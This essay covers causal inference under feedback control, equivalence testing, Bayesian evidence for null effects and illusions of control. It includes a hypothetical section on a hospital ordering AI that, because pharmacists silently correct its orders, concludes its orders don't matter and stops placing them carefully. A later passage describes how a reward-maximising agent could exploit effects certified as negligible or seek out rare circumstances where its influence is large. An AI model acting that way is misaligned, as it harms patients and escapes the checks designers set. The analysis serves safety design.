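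The window also affects how much fuel the heater burns, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it affects nothing. A controller moves an influence somewhere else rather than removing it. In another of Kennaway's examples, a candle next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the heater turns down until the air around the thermostat returns to the set temperature. Someone who noticed only that the heater slows down when the candle is lit might look for a device that detects candles.

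### How to find the hidden influence

The simplest way to find the window's influence is to measure the heater as well as the room. In the first simulation, the heater's output matched the disturbance almost perfectly, with the sign reversed. But this doesn't always work. Kennaway also simulated a controller whose output accumulates in its surroundings, as heat does in a room. One disturbance acted directly on the controlled variable, P, yet its correlation was 0.001 with P and −0.031 with the output, O. The output in that system offsets the disturbance's rate of change rather than its current size, so an observer who compared output and disturbance at the same moment would miss the connection.

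Measuring quickly can also help. In the idealised model, a thermometer reading taken one minute after the window opens would show about 90% of the full effect if the heating needs ten minutes to react. But fast disturbances don't reveal every link. Kennaway repeated the first simulation with a gain of 1 and disturbances about ten times faster than the controller's reactions. P then followed D closely because the controller could not keep up, but O and P were still uncorrelated.

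An experimenter who can reach the heater can lock its output and then open the window. The heater can't compensate, so the temperature falls by the full 5 degrees. Setting the temperature itself is harder. Kennaway points out that the experimenter either overpowers the controller, which puts it in a state it would not normally enter, or just adds another disturbance for it to counteract.

Large actions can also reveal an influence that small ones do not. Suppose each open window would cool a building by 2 degrees, and the heating can make up for at most 6 degrees.

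| Windows open | Cooling the heater makes up for | Change in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 degrees | 0 |
| 2 | 4 degrees | 0 |
| 3 | 6 degrees | 0 |
| 4 | 6 degrees | −2 degrees |
| 5 | 6 degrees | −4 degrees |

An agent that had never opened more than three windows could collect any amount of data without seeing an effect. Opening a fourth would cool the building as much as it would if there were no thermostat.

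Kennaway also describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, from the work of William Powers, in which an experimenter applies a disturbance that should affect some quantity by a known mechanism. If the quantity barely moves, something is probably counteracting the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for another variable that changes in the opposite direction. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for the controller to handle.

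The test depends on knowing beforehand that the disturbance should have had an effect. A person who knows that cold air cools rooms will find the steady thermometer suspicious. An agent that has learned everything it knows about windows from this one building has no reason to be suspicious, and will conclude that windows don't affect temperature.

### Discovering causes by intervention alone

Locking the heater before opening the window is a special case of a general method. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) propose using interventions to find out which causal links exist, and not just to settle the direction of links already found from correlations. In their main example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and the two effects cancel, so suppressing A has no visible effect on C.

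Their method first intervenes on each variable separately and notes what changes. Intervening on A changes B, and intervening on B changes C, so the method lists A as a possible cause of C even though C did not change when A did. It then tests each possible direct link by fixing the variables on the other routes and intervening again. With B fixed, suppressing A does change C, so the method keeps the arrow from A to C.

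This requires a much weaker assumption than faithfulness. It requires only that an intervention change an effect when a single route leads to it, so that no second route could cancel the first. In linear models, the strong version of the assumption requires every arrow to have strength at least λ. For a graph with three variables, three arrows and λ = 0.01, about 3% of the possible models violate this, while about 6% violate strong faithfulness.

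Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each. With strong interventions and no limit on how many variables it could fix at once, it made about four errors per graph. On graphs with cancelling routes, two methods that also use correlations made about 15 to 19 errors, while this method recovered most of the arrows. Its advantage disappeared when the interventions were weak, shifting a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise.

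The method can therefore find an influence that another route hides, which observing A and C alone cannot do. Its assumptions exclude a thermostat, though, because they require a causal graph without loops. Heating affects temperature and temperature affects heating, so the first step would list each as a cause of the other. The second step goes through the variables in order from causes to effects, and a loop has no such order. The method also assumes no hidden common causes, and that the experimenter can set each variable regardless of its usual causes.

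Fixing whatever compensates and then trying again still makes sense for a thermostat, but the experimenter has to know what compensates and be able to control it. If nobody had measured gene B in the example above, no intervention on A would have changed C, and the method would have found no link between them.

Benchmarks for causal discovery from time series also leave out feedback. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on simulated data that broke common assumptions in 33 ways. In two of these, one variable affected another by two routes, whose strengths were adjusted in five steps until they cancelled completely. Averaged over all 33, methods that rely on tests of independence did worse than most of the others at finding delayed effects. The best known of them, PCMCI, made about 0.60 errors per true link, slightly more than the 0.58 made by a simple table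 of correlations. The best method, which fits a model to all the variables together, made 0.41.

These averages are little evidence about cancellation in particular and no evidence about controllers, since Stein and colleagues deliberately excluded genuine feedback loops. Their cancellations are also easier to detect than a thermostat's. The compensating variable is in the data and has a good deal of random variation of its own, so a method can compare moments when that variable has the same value. A good controller's output follows the disturbance so closely that almost no variation remains for such comparisons.

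### Should we expect evolved and designed systems to hide effects?

Philosophers have objected that many cancellations have a cause rather than arising by chance, which weakens the case for ignoring them. Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover argued that cancellation is likely when a policymaker wants two effects to cancel. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) extends the point to evolution. Organisms survive by keeping quantities such as temperature and blood sugar steady, so natural selection favours mechanisms that cancel disturbances. Andersen adds that these cancellations matter most to experimenters who use correlations to work out the causal graph, because they don't yet know which experiment would expose the hidden link.

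One reply is that a preference for faithful models doesn't have to depend on probability. Weinberger argues that a cancellation can be a coincidence without being improbable, and that models without one are preferable for reasons of prediction and explanation. Even if that is right, it supports a rule for choosing between models, and a scientist who follows the rule when studying a body, which regulates many quantities, will still sometimes leave a real cause out of the model.

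Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, goes further and accepts that the usual defences of faithfulness fail for self-regulating systems. One such system is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. Weinberger argues that this differs from a cancellation between separate causal paths, and that we should expect such cases to be widespread. But Weinberger doesn't think they undermine causal inference, because models at different time scales can each be correct. For example, an extra load slows the engine over a second but has no effect on its speed over a minute.

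Kennaway is more pessimistic and concludes that no method that requires faithfulness can be applied to control systems. Kennaway and Weinberger agree about how such systems behave and differ mainly over what a causal model is for. Weinberger's answer is enough to predict the engine's speed while the governor works, but someone who has seen only the slow time scale needs more than that to predict what an extra load will do after the governor breaks.

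### An AI system whose effects people correct

People can also act as the controller. The following application to AI is an inference from the examples above, not a result from any of these studies.

Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a hospital, and pharmacists adjust its orders every evening to keep two weeks' supply on the shelves. They cancel part of any order that is too large and buy more when an order is too small. The system's records would show about two weeks' supply whatever it ordered, even if it varied its orders at random for a year. It would then have good evidence that its orders don't affect the stock, and the evidence would be even better if the pharmacists were more careful. Predictions based on that belief would also be accurate.

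The belief becomes false when the pharmacists stop adjusting the orders. That might happen because the hospital cuts staff, because the system starts placing orders faster than anyone can check them, or because it places one order too large to cancel in time, like the fourth window. The pharmacists might also come to trust the system because the shelves are always properly stocked, even though their own adjustments kept them that way. Once the adjustments stop, the orders determine the stock, and a system that still believes its orders make no difference has no reason to place them carefully.

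If its records included the pharmacists' changes, the system could learn that its orders have consequences, just as an observer can learn about the window from the heater. It could see that it creates work for the pharmacists and estimate roughly how far the stock would have drifted without them. To check that estimate, someone would have to suspend the changes for a while, preferably in a simulated pharmacy so that no patient goes without medicine.

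## A randomised experiment that shows an effect is negligible

An agent that can choose its actions by coin toss avoids the smoking observer's problem, because no hidden common cause affects the coin. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between action 0 and action 1, then records whether some event happens, and that no trial affects the next. The average effect of the action is the event's probability after action 1 minus its probability after action 0. A finite number of trials always leaves some uncertainty about this difference, so the agent can show that it is smaller than some stated size, but not that it is exactly zero.

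### Why finding no effect is not enough

If an event happens about half the time and an agent tries each of two actions 100 times, the observed difference in the event's frequency has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A significance test at the 5% level then detects an effect only if the observed difference exceeds about 14 points. If one action raises the event's probability by 10 points, the test misses this about 70% of the time. An agent that hoped to find no effect could therefore make that result likely by running a small experiment.

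An equivalence test avoids this by reversing the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin, Δ, which is the largest effect that will count as negligible. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, describe the procedure known as two one-sided tests as perhaps the most widely used. It has three steps:

1. Assume that the effect is Δ or more, and reject this if the observed difference is far enough below Δ.
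2. Assume that the effect is −Δ or less, and reject this if the observed difference is far enough above −Δ.
3. Conclude that the effect is negligible only if the data reject both assumptions.

At the 5% level, "far enough" means 1.645 standard errors, which gives the rule

```
observed difference + 1.645 standard errors <  Δ
observed difference − 1.645 standard errors > −Δ
```

The left-hand sides are the two ends of an ordinary 90% confidence interval, so the effect counts as negligible if the whole interval lies inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% test because the effect cannot be both above Δ and below −Δ, so only one of the two assumptions can be true and wrongly rejected.

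The table applies both kinds of test to four possible results, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Trials per action | Observed difference (points) | 90% interval | Significant effect? | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | −11.6 to 11.6 | no | not shown |
| 13,500 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | no | yes |
| 13,500 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | yes | not shown |
| 1,350,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | yes | yes |

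In the first row, the two actions gave identical results, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of 11 points. In the last row, the action almost certainly has an effect, and the experiment shows that it is small.

### How many trials a margin needs

With n trials per action, the standard error is √(0.5/n) for an event that happens half the time. If the action truly has no effect, the observed difference falls within 1.645 standard errors of zero in 90% of experiments. The test needs a further 1.645 standard errors between the observed difference and the margin. For a 90% chance of passing, the margin must therefore be 3.29 standard errors wide, which gives

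n = 5.41 / Δ².

| Margin | Trials per action |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 540 |
| 2 points | 13,500 |
| 0.2 points | 1.35 million |
| 0.02 points | 135 million |

Ruling out an effect takes about as many trials as detecting one of the same size. An ordinary significance test needs about 13,100 trials per action for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 2 percentage points. Showing that an effect is negligible takes many trials because the margin is small, and a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

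The figures also assume that the true effect is zero. If it is 1 point and the margin is 2, the experimenter needs about 43,000 trials per action instead of 13,500. If something compensates for the action, as a thermostat does, the result holds only while it keeps compensating.

### What a maximiser could still gain

Whether an effect of 0.2 percentage points is negligible depends on how much the event is worth. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 units of reward whenever the event happens, and 1.35 million trials per action have shown that the effect is below 0.002. By choosing the better action, the agent could still gain up to 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units each time on average, which may matter to an agent that maximises its expected reward.

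To guarantee that the agent could gain at most g more units from an event worth V units, the experiment needs about 5.41 × (V/g)² trials per action. If the event is worth a million units instead of 1,000, limiting the possible gain to 2 units takes about 1.35 trillion trials per action. Designers often most want to rule out influence over the events with the most reward attached, and those events need the largest experiments.

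A maximiser also acts on its best estimate of the effect, not on the bound, and that estimate is almost never exactly zero, even after the test has passed. If the observed difference is 0.0005 in favour of action 1, the agent expects to gain about half a unit by choosing it, and will choose it every time if the actions are otherwise equally good. Setting a smaller margin for the test would not make the agent indifferent.

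The bound is still useful if the agent would have to give something up. If choosing action 1 means giving up 3 units and the agent could gain at most 2, action 1 is not worth choosing for the sake of the event. A designer who knows the bound could set a penalty larger than the possible gain, but would have to raise it if the event became more valuable to the agent.

### Who sets the margin

Regulators of clinical trials require the experimenter to fix the margin in advance. Koobs and Koning trace this rule to guidelines from 1998 and 2000, which call for a conservative margin based on statistical and clinical judgement, and report that the European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft keeps the rule. The rule makes sense because an experimenter who chooses the margin after seeing the data can make almost any result count as negligible. An agent that may use its influence only where the influence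 is negligible could do the same, and so could a company that wants to release the agent. People who would be harmed have more reason to choose a strict margin.

The test's guarantee is only as good as the margin chosen for it, and Koobs and Koning object that hardly anyone can justify a particular margin. They propose reporting the smallest margin at which the test would have passed, which is 1.4 points for the second row of the results table. With a 5% test, the true effect is smaller than the reported margin in at least 95% of experiments.

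Earlier statisticians thought this idea too informal to replace a test. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out that the data pass the test at the reported margin by construction. Ng added that an identical second experiment would pass at that margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a procedure should be judged by what it guarantees to someone making a decision. They prove that if a loss never falls as the effect grows, then with 95% probability the loss from any decision is no greater than it would be if the effect equalled the reported margin. In the reward example, a designer can multiply the reported margin by 1,000 to find how much the agent might still gain, and redo the calculation if the reward changes. The verdict "negligible at 2 points" is enough on its own only if the loss depends solely on whether the effect is above or below 2 points.

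This answers the objections, because neither Ng nor Campbell and Gustafson dispute that the reported margin is a valid upper limit. The designer must still decide how large a loss to accept, but that is easier than deciding which effects are negligible in general.

An experimenter can also cheat by choosing the confidence level after seeing the data. A 95% guarantee fails if the experimenter looks at the margins for many levels and picks a convenient one. Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Their method produces a curve of margins, one for each level, and the experimenter may choose any of them after seeing the data. The guarantee then holds on average, in that the actual chance of error divided by the stated chance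 is at most 1 in expectation.

E-values from independent experiments can also be multiplied, and Koobs and Koning extend the method to experimenters who check their results as they go. The extended method would suit an agent that keeps acting and learning. If such an agent ran an ordinary equivalence test after every trial and stopped the first time the test passed, its chance of wrongly concluding that the effect is negligible would exceed 5%.

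### Bayesian evidence for exactly zero

A Bayesian can become nearly certain that an effect is exactly zero, but only if their prior gives that possibility some probability. A smooth prior over all possible effects gives it a probability of zero, and no data can raise that. The usual solution is to put half the prior probability on an effect of exactly zero and spread the other half over a normal distribution centred on zero. *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance* (2013) uses this prior as its standard case.

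Suppose that each observation equals the effect plus normal noise with a standard deviation of one, and that the normal part of the prior also has a standard deviation of one. If the estimate is z standard errors from zero, n observations multiply the odds in favour of zero by

√(1 + n) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)).

The strongest possible evidence for a zero effect is an estimate of exactly zero. The factor is then √(1 + n), or about 100 for 10,000 observations, which raises even odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of zero. Reaching a million to one would take a trillion observations. Evidence against zero accumulates much faster. If 10,000 observations give an estimate of 0.1, which is 10 standard errors from zero, the odds against zero are about 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1.

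Evidence for a zero effect grows slowly because the prior on nonzero effects gives considerable probability to effects too small to distinguish from zero, so data that fit zero also fit many of the alternatives. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) states that evidence for a true zero grows as the square root of the sample size for any prior that is continuous and positive at zero, while evidence for a true effect typically grows exponentially. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) concludes that many standard Bayesian methods are only marginally better than significance tests at summarising evidence for no effect.

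Evidence for a zero effect accumulates faster under priors that give no probability to effects very near zero. Datta and colleagues prove that, with one family of these priors, the odds against a true zero shrink exponentially in √n. But these priors also make it easier to mistake a small effect for none. In the simulations in *Testing Un-Separated Hypotheses by Estimating a Distance*, one such prior favoured zero even when the effect was a reasonable distance from zero.

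The usual prior leads to the same mistake with smaller effects. With 10,000 observations, an estimate of 0.03 is three standard errors from zero and would pass almost any significance test, but the formula gives a factor of about 1, so the odds barely change. An estimate that only just passes a 5% significance test multiplies the odds in favour of zero by about 15. A Bayesian agent may therefore be fairly confident that an influence doesn't exist when an ordinary test would have detected it.

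The result also depends on which effect sizes the prior makes likely. If the normal part of the prior has a standard deviation of 10, the factor of 100 becomes 1,000, and if it has a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is about 10. Datta and colleagues propose reporting the evidence for a range of priors. In their example, 100 observations give an estimate one standard error from zero. The evidence for zero is strong against priors centred on effects above 0.32 standard deviations, but not against priors centred near 0.12. The choice of prior, like the choice of margin, therefore helps determine which effects count as negligible.

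Putting some prior probability on an effect of exactly zero reduces what a maximiser expects to gain from exploiting the effect, but not to zero. Suppose that 10,000 observations give an estimate of 0.005, and each unit of effect is worth 1,000 units of reward. With a smooth prior, the agent expects to gain about 5 units. With half its prior on zero, it gives the effect only about a 1% chance of existing and expects to gain about 0.06 units.

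A Bayesian who only wants to know whether the effect is small does not need to give exactly zero its own prior probability. With a smooth, wide prior and an estimate of zero from 10,000 observations, the probability that the effect lies within 0.02 of zero is about 95%, and it rises to 99.99% with 40,000 observations. This advantage disappears as the interval shrinks towards zero. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026) proves that the evidence for the interval then approaches the evidence for exactly zero.

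### Why no experiment covers every circumstance

The tests described so far concern the average effect over the circumstances in which the agent ran its trials. A designer might want the stronger guarantee that the effect is negligible in every circumstance. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no experiment can provide this guarantee without further assumptions.

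The paper considers researchers who have estimated a treatment's effect for each kind of person from a large observational study and want to check the estimates with a randomised trial. The difference function gives the true effect minus the estimate for each kind of person. The researchers want to show that this difference stays within chosen limits for everyone. The theorem shows that any test that confirms this claim at most 5% of the time when it is false also confirms it at most 5% of the time when it is true. Such a test does no better than ignoring the data and confirming the claim at random 5% of the time.

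If the observational estimate is zero for everyone, the difference function equals the effect. The theorem then applies to an agent trying to show that its action makes almost no difference in any circumstance. The theorem assumes that circumstances vary continuously, that the experimenter knows each action's probability, and that outcomes lie within known bounds. It places no limit on how abruptly the effect can change from one circumstance to the next.

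The proof starts with a world where the effect is negligible everywhere and builds a second world where the effect is sometimes large, but which would almost always give the same experimental results. For example, a set of circumstances might be so narrow that it comes up once in a trillion trials in the first world. In the second world, one trial in a billion is replaced with a trial from that set in which the action has the largest possible effect. About 99.9% of the trials in the set are then replacements, so the action almost completely determines the outcome there. Yet an experiment with a million trials has only a 0.1% chance of including a replacement. A larger experiment doesn't help, because the replacements can always be made rarer.

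The average effect is nearly the same in both worlds, so the theorem does not undermine the equivalence test with 13,500 trials per action. Because a yes-or-no outcome is bounded, circumstances that arise once in a billion trials can change the average effect by only about a billionth. If outcomes could be arbitrarily large, a rare circumstance could dominate the average effect, and no sample would put a limit on that effect. Bounded outcomes do not help establish the claim about every circumstance, because the theorem already assumes them.

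An effect that is negligible on average can still be large in a narrow set of circumstances, and this matters most for an agent that can choose where to act. During the experiment, the agent met those circumstances about as often as they arose by chance. If it later discovers them, it can seek them out, and the average from the experiment will no longer describe its influence.

An experiment can support the claim if the effect cannot change quickly between similar circumstances, because trials in one circumstance then limit how large the effect could be in those nearby. Fawkes and colleagues assume that the difference function is drawn from a Gaussian process, a family of random functions whose smoothness the researcher specifies, and that its steepness is limited. They then derive limits on the function that hold for all circumstances at once with a chosen probability.

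This becomes harder as the number of relevant features grows. An experimenter who divides each feature into ten ranges has ten cells to test with one feature and ten billion with ten features. Fawkes and colleagues also simulated experiments with ten features and 1,000 trials, in which the difference really was a draw from a Gaussian process. Their method's ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 79% of the time. Their theorem gives wider limits than these intervals, but the result suggests caution even when the assumption is correct.

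Experiments can still refute a claim that the effect is negligible everywhere, because some large effects are common enough to show up. Failing to refute the claim is only weak evidence for it, because the experiment may have been too small or may have missed the circumstances in which the effect is large.

### Individual cases

Averages can also hide effects that vary between cases. In the parity example, changing the action would change every outcome, yet the average effect is zero, so no equivalence test on the average could detect the action's influence.

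Randomisation tests can show that a treatment has an effect. The classic version tests Fisher's hypothesis that the treatment affected nobody. If that is true, each person's outcome would have been the same under any assignment, so the experimenter can reassign the treatment labels at random many times and check whether the real difference between groups is unusually large compared with the differences under the reassigned labels. Critics call the hypothesis uninteresting because few treatments have exactly no effect on anyone. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, show that many one-sided tests of this kind are also valid for a bounded null, such as "the treatment raised nobody's outcome by more than c", however the effects vary from person to person within that bound.

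Their example compares chromosome damage in 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not. They treat the exposure as if it had been randomly assigned. The test rejects the hypothesis that benzene harmed nobody, and shows with 90% confidence that the largest individual effect is at least 14.23. It also shows that benzene would harm at least 15 of the 40 people, at least nine of them by 5 or more. The 90% confidence covers all these statements jointly, so they need no correction for multiple comparisons.

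Each statement gives a minimum for how large an effect is or how many people have one. None gives a useful maximum for the most affected person, because nobody saw that person's outcome under the other treatment, and it could have been very different. Testing bounded nulls can therefore prove that an agent influences some individual cases, but cannot prove that it influences none.

An action can make a difference in a particular case only if the event would happen under at least one of the two actions. If the event has a probability of one in 1,000 under each, the action makes a difference in at most two cases in 1,000. If the event happens half the time under each, the action could make a difference in every case. An agent can therefore learn that it rarely influences an event that almost never or almost always happens, but it can't learn this about an event that happens half the time.

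Individual effects are even harder to study when an action cannot be undone. Chen (2026), in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, considers experiments in which every unit starts untreated, switches to treatment at a random time and stays treated. A company might introduce an AI system this way, one office after another. Rejecting a bounded null shows that the effect exceeded the bound for at least one unit in at least one period. A related test can show that it did so in at least a given number of unit-periods.

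Chen's tests assume that an outcome depends only on whether the unit is currently treated, not on how long ago treatment began or when an untreated unit will receive it. If the researcher rules out only one of these two timing effects, a standard comparison of means has a worst-case p-value of 1 for every possible dataset, so the test can never reject its null hypothesis. Testing becomes possible again if the researcher assumes a limit on how much timing matters. Longer records add little power by themselves, since the units are randomised only once. With three offices and eight possible starting dates for each, there are 512 possible assignments however many years of data the company collects.

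### Many variables at once

An agent can use the same trials to test its influence on many variables, but each test adds a chance of error. If 1,000 variables all have effects exactly at the margin, testing each at the 5% level will wrongly find about 50 of the effects negligible. To keep the chance of even one such error below 5%, the agent can divide the significance level by 1,000. At a margin of 2 points, this raises the number of trials needed per action from 13,500 to about 38,000. A million variables would require about 61,000.

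These increases are modest, but small effects on many variables can add up. If each of 1,000 events is worth 1,000 units and each effect is below 0.002, an action that shifts all of them in the right direction could gain up to 2,000 units. Bounding the total directly takes fewer trials than shrinking each margin a thousandfold. If the events are independent, showing that the total gain is below 2 units takes about 1.35 billion trials per action, a thousand times as many as for one event.

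Testing each variable separately also misses effects on combinations. An action might determine whether two events happen together, even though each still happens half the time. A thousand variables form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and an agent could influence any of these without detectably affecting any variable on its own.

### Reversing the test in causal discovery

The PC algorithm also has to run many tests, but on observational data. It deletes the link between two variables whenever it finds an independence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that the reliability of such algorithms depends on the power of their tests. When power is low, the algorithm misses real dependences and deletes links it should keep.

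Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, replaces each significance test with an equivalence test. The algorithm assumes that the correlation between two variables, with some set of others held fixed, is at least δ in size. It deletes the link only if the data reject this. For normally distributed data, the rule is to delete when

|z(r)| < z(δ) − 1.64/√(n − s − 3),

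where r is the estimated correlation, s is the number of variables held fixed, and z(x) = ½ ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)), a transformation that gives the estimate a nearly constant standard error.

Malinsky argues that the right test depends on the purpose. A geneticist looking for a few promising genes among thousands wants to avoid false links, because following them up is expensive. Someone choosing which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect has more reason to worry about leaving out real links, because each link left out is an assumption that may bias the estimate. An agent that believes it has no influence over something is also assuming that a link is absent.

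In simulations with ten variables and an average of seven neighbours each, the standard algorithm missed up to 40% of the true links, even with large samples and lenient significance levels. In one example with 6,400 observations, the true graph had 30 of the 45 possible links. The standard algorithm kept 19 links and Malinsky's version kept 38. Malinsky also used the graphs to estimate one variable's effect on another and compared the results with estimates from the true graph.

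| Observations | Method | Mean squared error | Average width of the range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | standard | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 500 | equivalence | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | standard | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | equivalence | 0.005 | 0.22 |

The equivalence version did better partly because its ranges were 16 to 20 times as wide, and the error counts as zero if the range includes the estimate from the true graph. The standard algorithm usually gave a single answer, often from the wrong graph.

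The difference also appears in real data. Malinsky studied 3,255 Americans aged 65 or over to estimate how an industrial chemical, perfluorononanoic acid, affects blood sugar. The standard algorithm deleted 20 of 28 possible links and left nothing connecting the chemical to blood sugar, so a researcher using it would have concluded that the chemical had no effect. The equivalence version deleted six links, and its estimates of the effect varied by a factor of about 4.5, depending on which of the remaining graphs was correct.

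The reversed test still deletes real links. With a margin chosen automatically from the data, Malinsky's version kept about 79% of the true links at 500 observations and 86% at 5,000. One likely reason is that the 5% error rate applies to each test, while the algorithm can test each link many times, holding a different set of variables fixed each time, and deletes the link if any one test indicates that it is negligible. With ten variables, each pair has up to 256 such sets.

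The margin also depends little on the stakes. Malinsky allows researchers to set it from background knowledge, but the simulations used a constant divided by √n, where n is the sample size. A correlation of 0.05 could therefore count as negligible in a sample of 500 and substantial in a sample of 5,000, whatever the consequences of ignoring it.

Malinsky proves that the probability that the estimated graph includes every true link approaches 1 as the sample grows. The proof assumes faithfulness and that every nonzero correlation the algorithm might test is at least as large as the margin. The smoking model violates the second assumption at any margin above 0.009, so with enough data the reversed test would also delete the link between smoking and disease.

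## People and language models judging a cause that does nothing

An equivalence test needs a margin, a large sample and trials of both actions. People usually decide whether they control something without any of these. Psychologists have studied how people make this judgment by giving them an action that has no effect.

### A light that comes on regardless

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave students a button and a light bulb. On each trial the student chose whether to press the button, and the light then came on or stayed off regardless of the choice. Afterwards the experimenters asked the students how much control they had over the light. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) report in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* that students who were not depressed systematically overestimated their control, while mildly depressed students were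 better at recognising that they had none.

The standard measure of the relationship in such a record is the contingency, ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

*The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* (Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues, 2015) gives a 40-trial example in which the contingency is zero.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
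| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 |

The light came on in 15 of the 20 trials with a press and in 15 of the 20 without one, so ΔP = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. In a second version, the light came on in 5 of the 20 trials with a press and in 5 of the 20 without one. ΔP is again zero, so someone who judged by contingency would give both versions the same rating.

Because the experimenters set the schedule, there is no confounder, and ΔP estimates the average effect of pressing. But a real student's record is seldom exactly balanced, and with 40 trials even the balanced table is compatible with an effect of 0.2. Psychologists who count any rating above zero as an error are comparing the rating with a schedule that only the experimenters knew.

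### What makes people feel in control

That excuse would cover small errors in both directions, but people's errors are mostly in one direction and grow under known conditions. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review twenty years of their group's experiments, many of which replace the button with a fictitious drug that does nothing. Participants typically see 40 to 50 patients, some of whom take the drug, and then rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100.

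People rate a cause that does nothing as more effective when the outcome is frequent. For example, they rate a drug higher if 75% of patients recover with or without it than if 25% do. Ratings also rise with the frequency of the supposed cause, so a drug seems to work better when three quarters of the patients take it than when a quarter do. The two effects reinforce each other because people give extra weight to cases in which the cause and outcome coincide. Among 50 patients, about 32 will both take the drug and recover if each rate is 80%, but only about two will if each rate is 20%.

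Someone who wants an outcome tends to act often, so the action and the outcome coincide more often. In an experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 49 students tried to make a flash reappear on a screen by pressing the space bar. The flash came back quickly after 38 of 50 intervals, regardless of whether they pressed. On average, the students pressed on 75% of trials and rated their control at 37 out of 100. Those who pressed more gave higher ratings.

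Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants decided which patients to treat, while each member of a second group watched the record that one of the first group had produced. Both groups overrated the drug to a similar degree, which counts against vanity as the explanation. Taking part seems to matter mainly because people who take part act more often.

### Why constant action teaches nothing

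A student who presses on every trial learns how often the light follows a press, but not how often it would have come on anyway. The bottom row of the table is empty, so P(outcome | no action) is zero divided by zero and ΔP is undefined.

A simple learning rule shows what can fill the gap. Matute and colleagues simulated the Rescorla–Wagner algorithm, which stores a strength for the action and another for the surroundings, such as the room. The sum of the strengths present on a trial is the prediction. After the trial, each of them changes by

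learning rate × (outcome − prediction),

where the outcome is 1 or 0. In their simulation the action's strength changed three times as fast as that of the surroundings. When cause and outcome were both frequent, the action's strength at first rose well above zero, but after many trials it fell back towards zero.

The action's strength falls because of the trials where the learner doesn't act. On those trials only the surroundings can gain strength, until they alone predict the outcome at its true rate of, say, 80%. On trials with the action, the two strengths together then predict too high a rate, so the action's strength drops. If the learner always acts, this never happens. Both strengths start at zero and respond to the same errors, so the action keeps three quarters of the total. The total settles around 0.8, with 0.6 for the action and 0.2 for the surroundings, and further trials don't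 change the division. The division depends entirely on the learning rates, which don't reflect whether the action affects the outcome.

People sometimes make the same choice every time. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024), participants chose whether to treat each of 40 patients. In the first two experiments, 42 of 503 participants treated either everyone or no one, so the researchers could not compute a contingency for them, although these participants still rated the drug.

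Anything that makes people act less often can help them recognize that a cause does nothing. In another experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, a useless drug had side effects for one group of participants and none for the other. Participants gave the harmless version more often and believed more strongly that it worked. A useless remedy without side effects may therefore keep its reputation partly because people have no reason to stop taking it.

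### Chance correlations in a person's own data

People might also report control because what they observe happens, by chance, to look like control. Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, tested this with 48 adults, who made circular hand movements while watching a dot on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants could not see their hands, and after each trial they said whether they had controlled the dot. They said yes on 88% of the trials where they had control and on 36% of the trials where they did not.

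The researchers then measured how closely the dot happened to match the hand on each trial. Participants were more likely to claim control when the match was closer, even on trials where they had none. A model in which decisions depended only on this match accounted for 66.5% of the variation between participants in their tendency to claim control. Adding a general bias towards answering "yes" raised the figure to 66.9%, which was not a significant improvement. On this evidence, a learner that tracks correlations well and does not overrate itself can still falsely report control.

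Such mistakes were easy to make in this task because every replayed movement was also a circle in the same direction, so it usually resembled what the hand was doing. In the drug experiments, chance correlations seem to matter less. Chow and colleagues found that the correlation between participants' ratings and the contingency they happened to experience was only 0.20 in one experiment and 0.29 in another, which explains 4% and 8% of the variation in ratings. Whether 20% or 80% of patients recovered explained about a fifth of the variation. Chance correlations cannot account for this effect of the recovery rate, because for a given number of treated and untreated patients, ΔP varies by chance as much at 20% as at 80%. Something else must make people believe more readily in a cause when its outcome is common.

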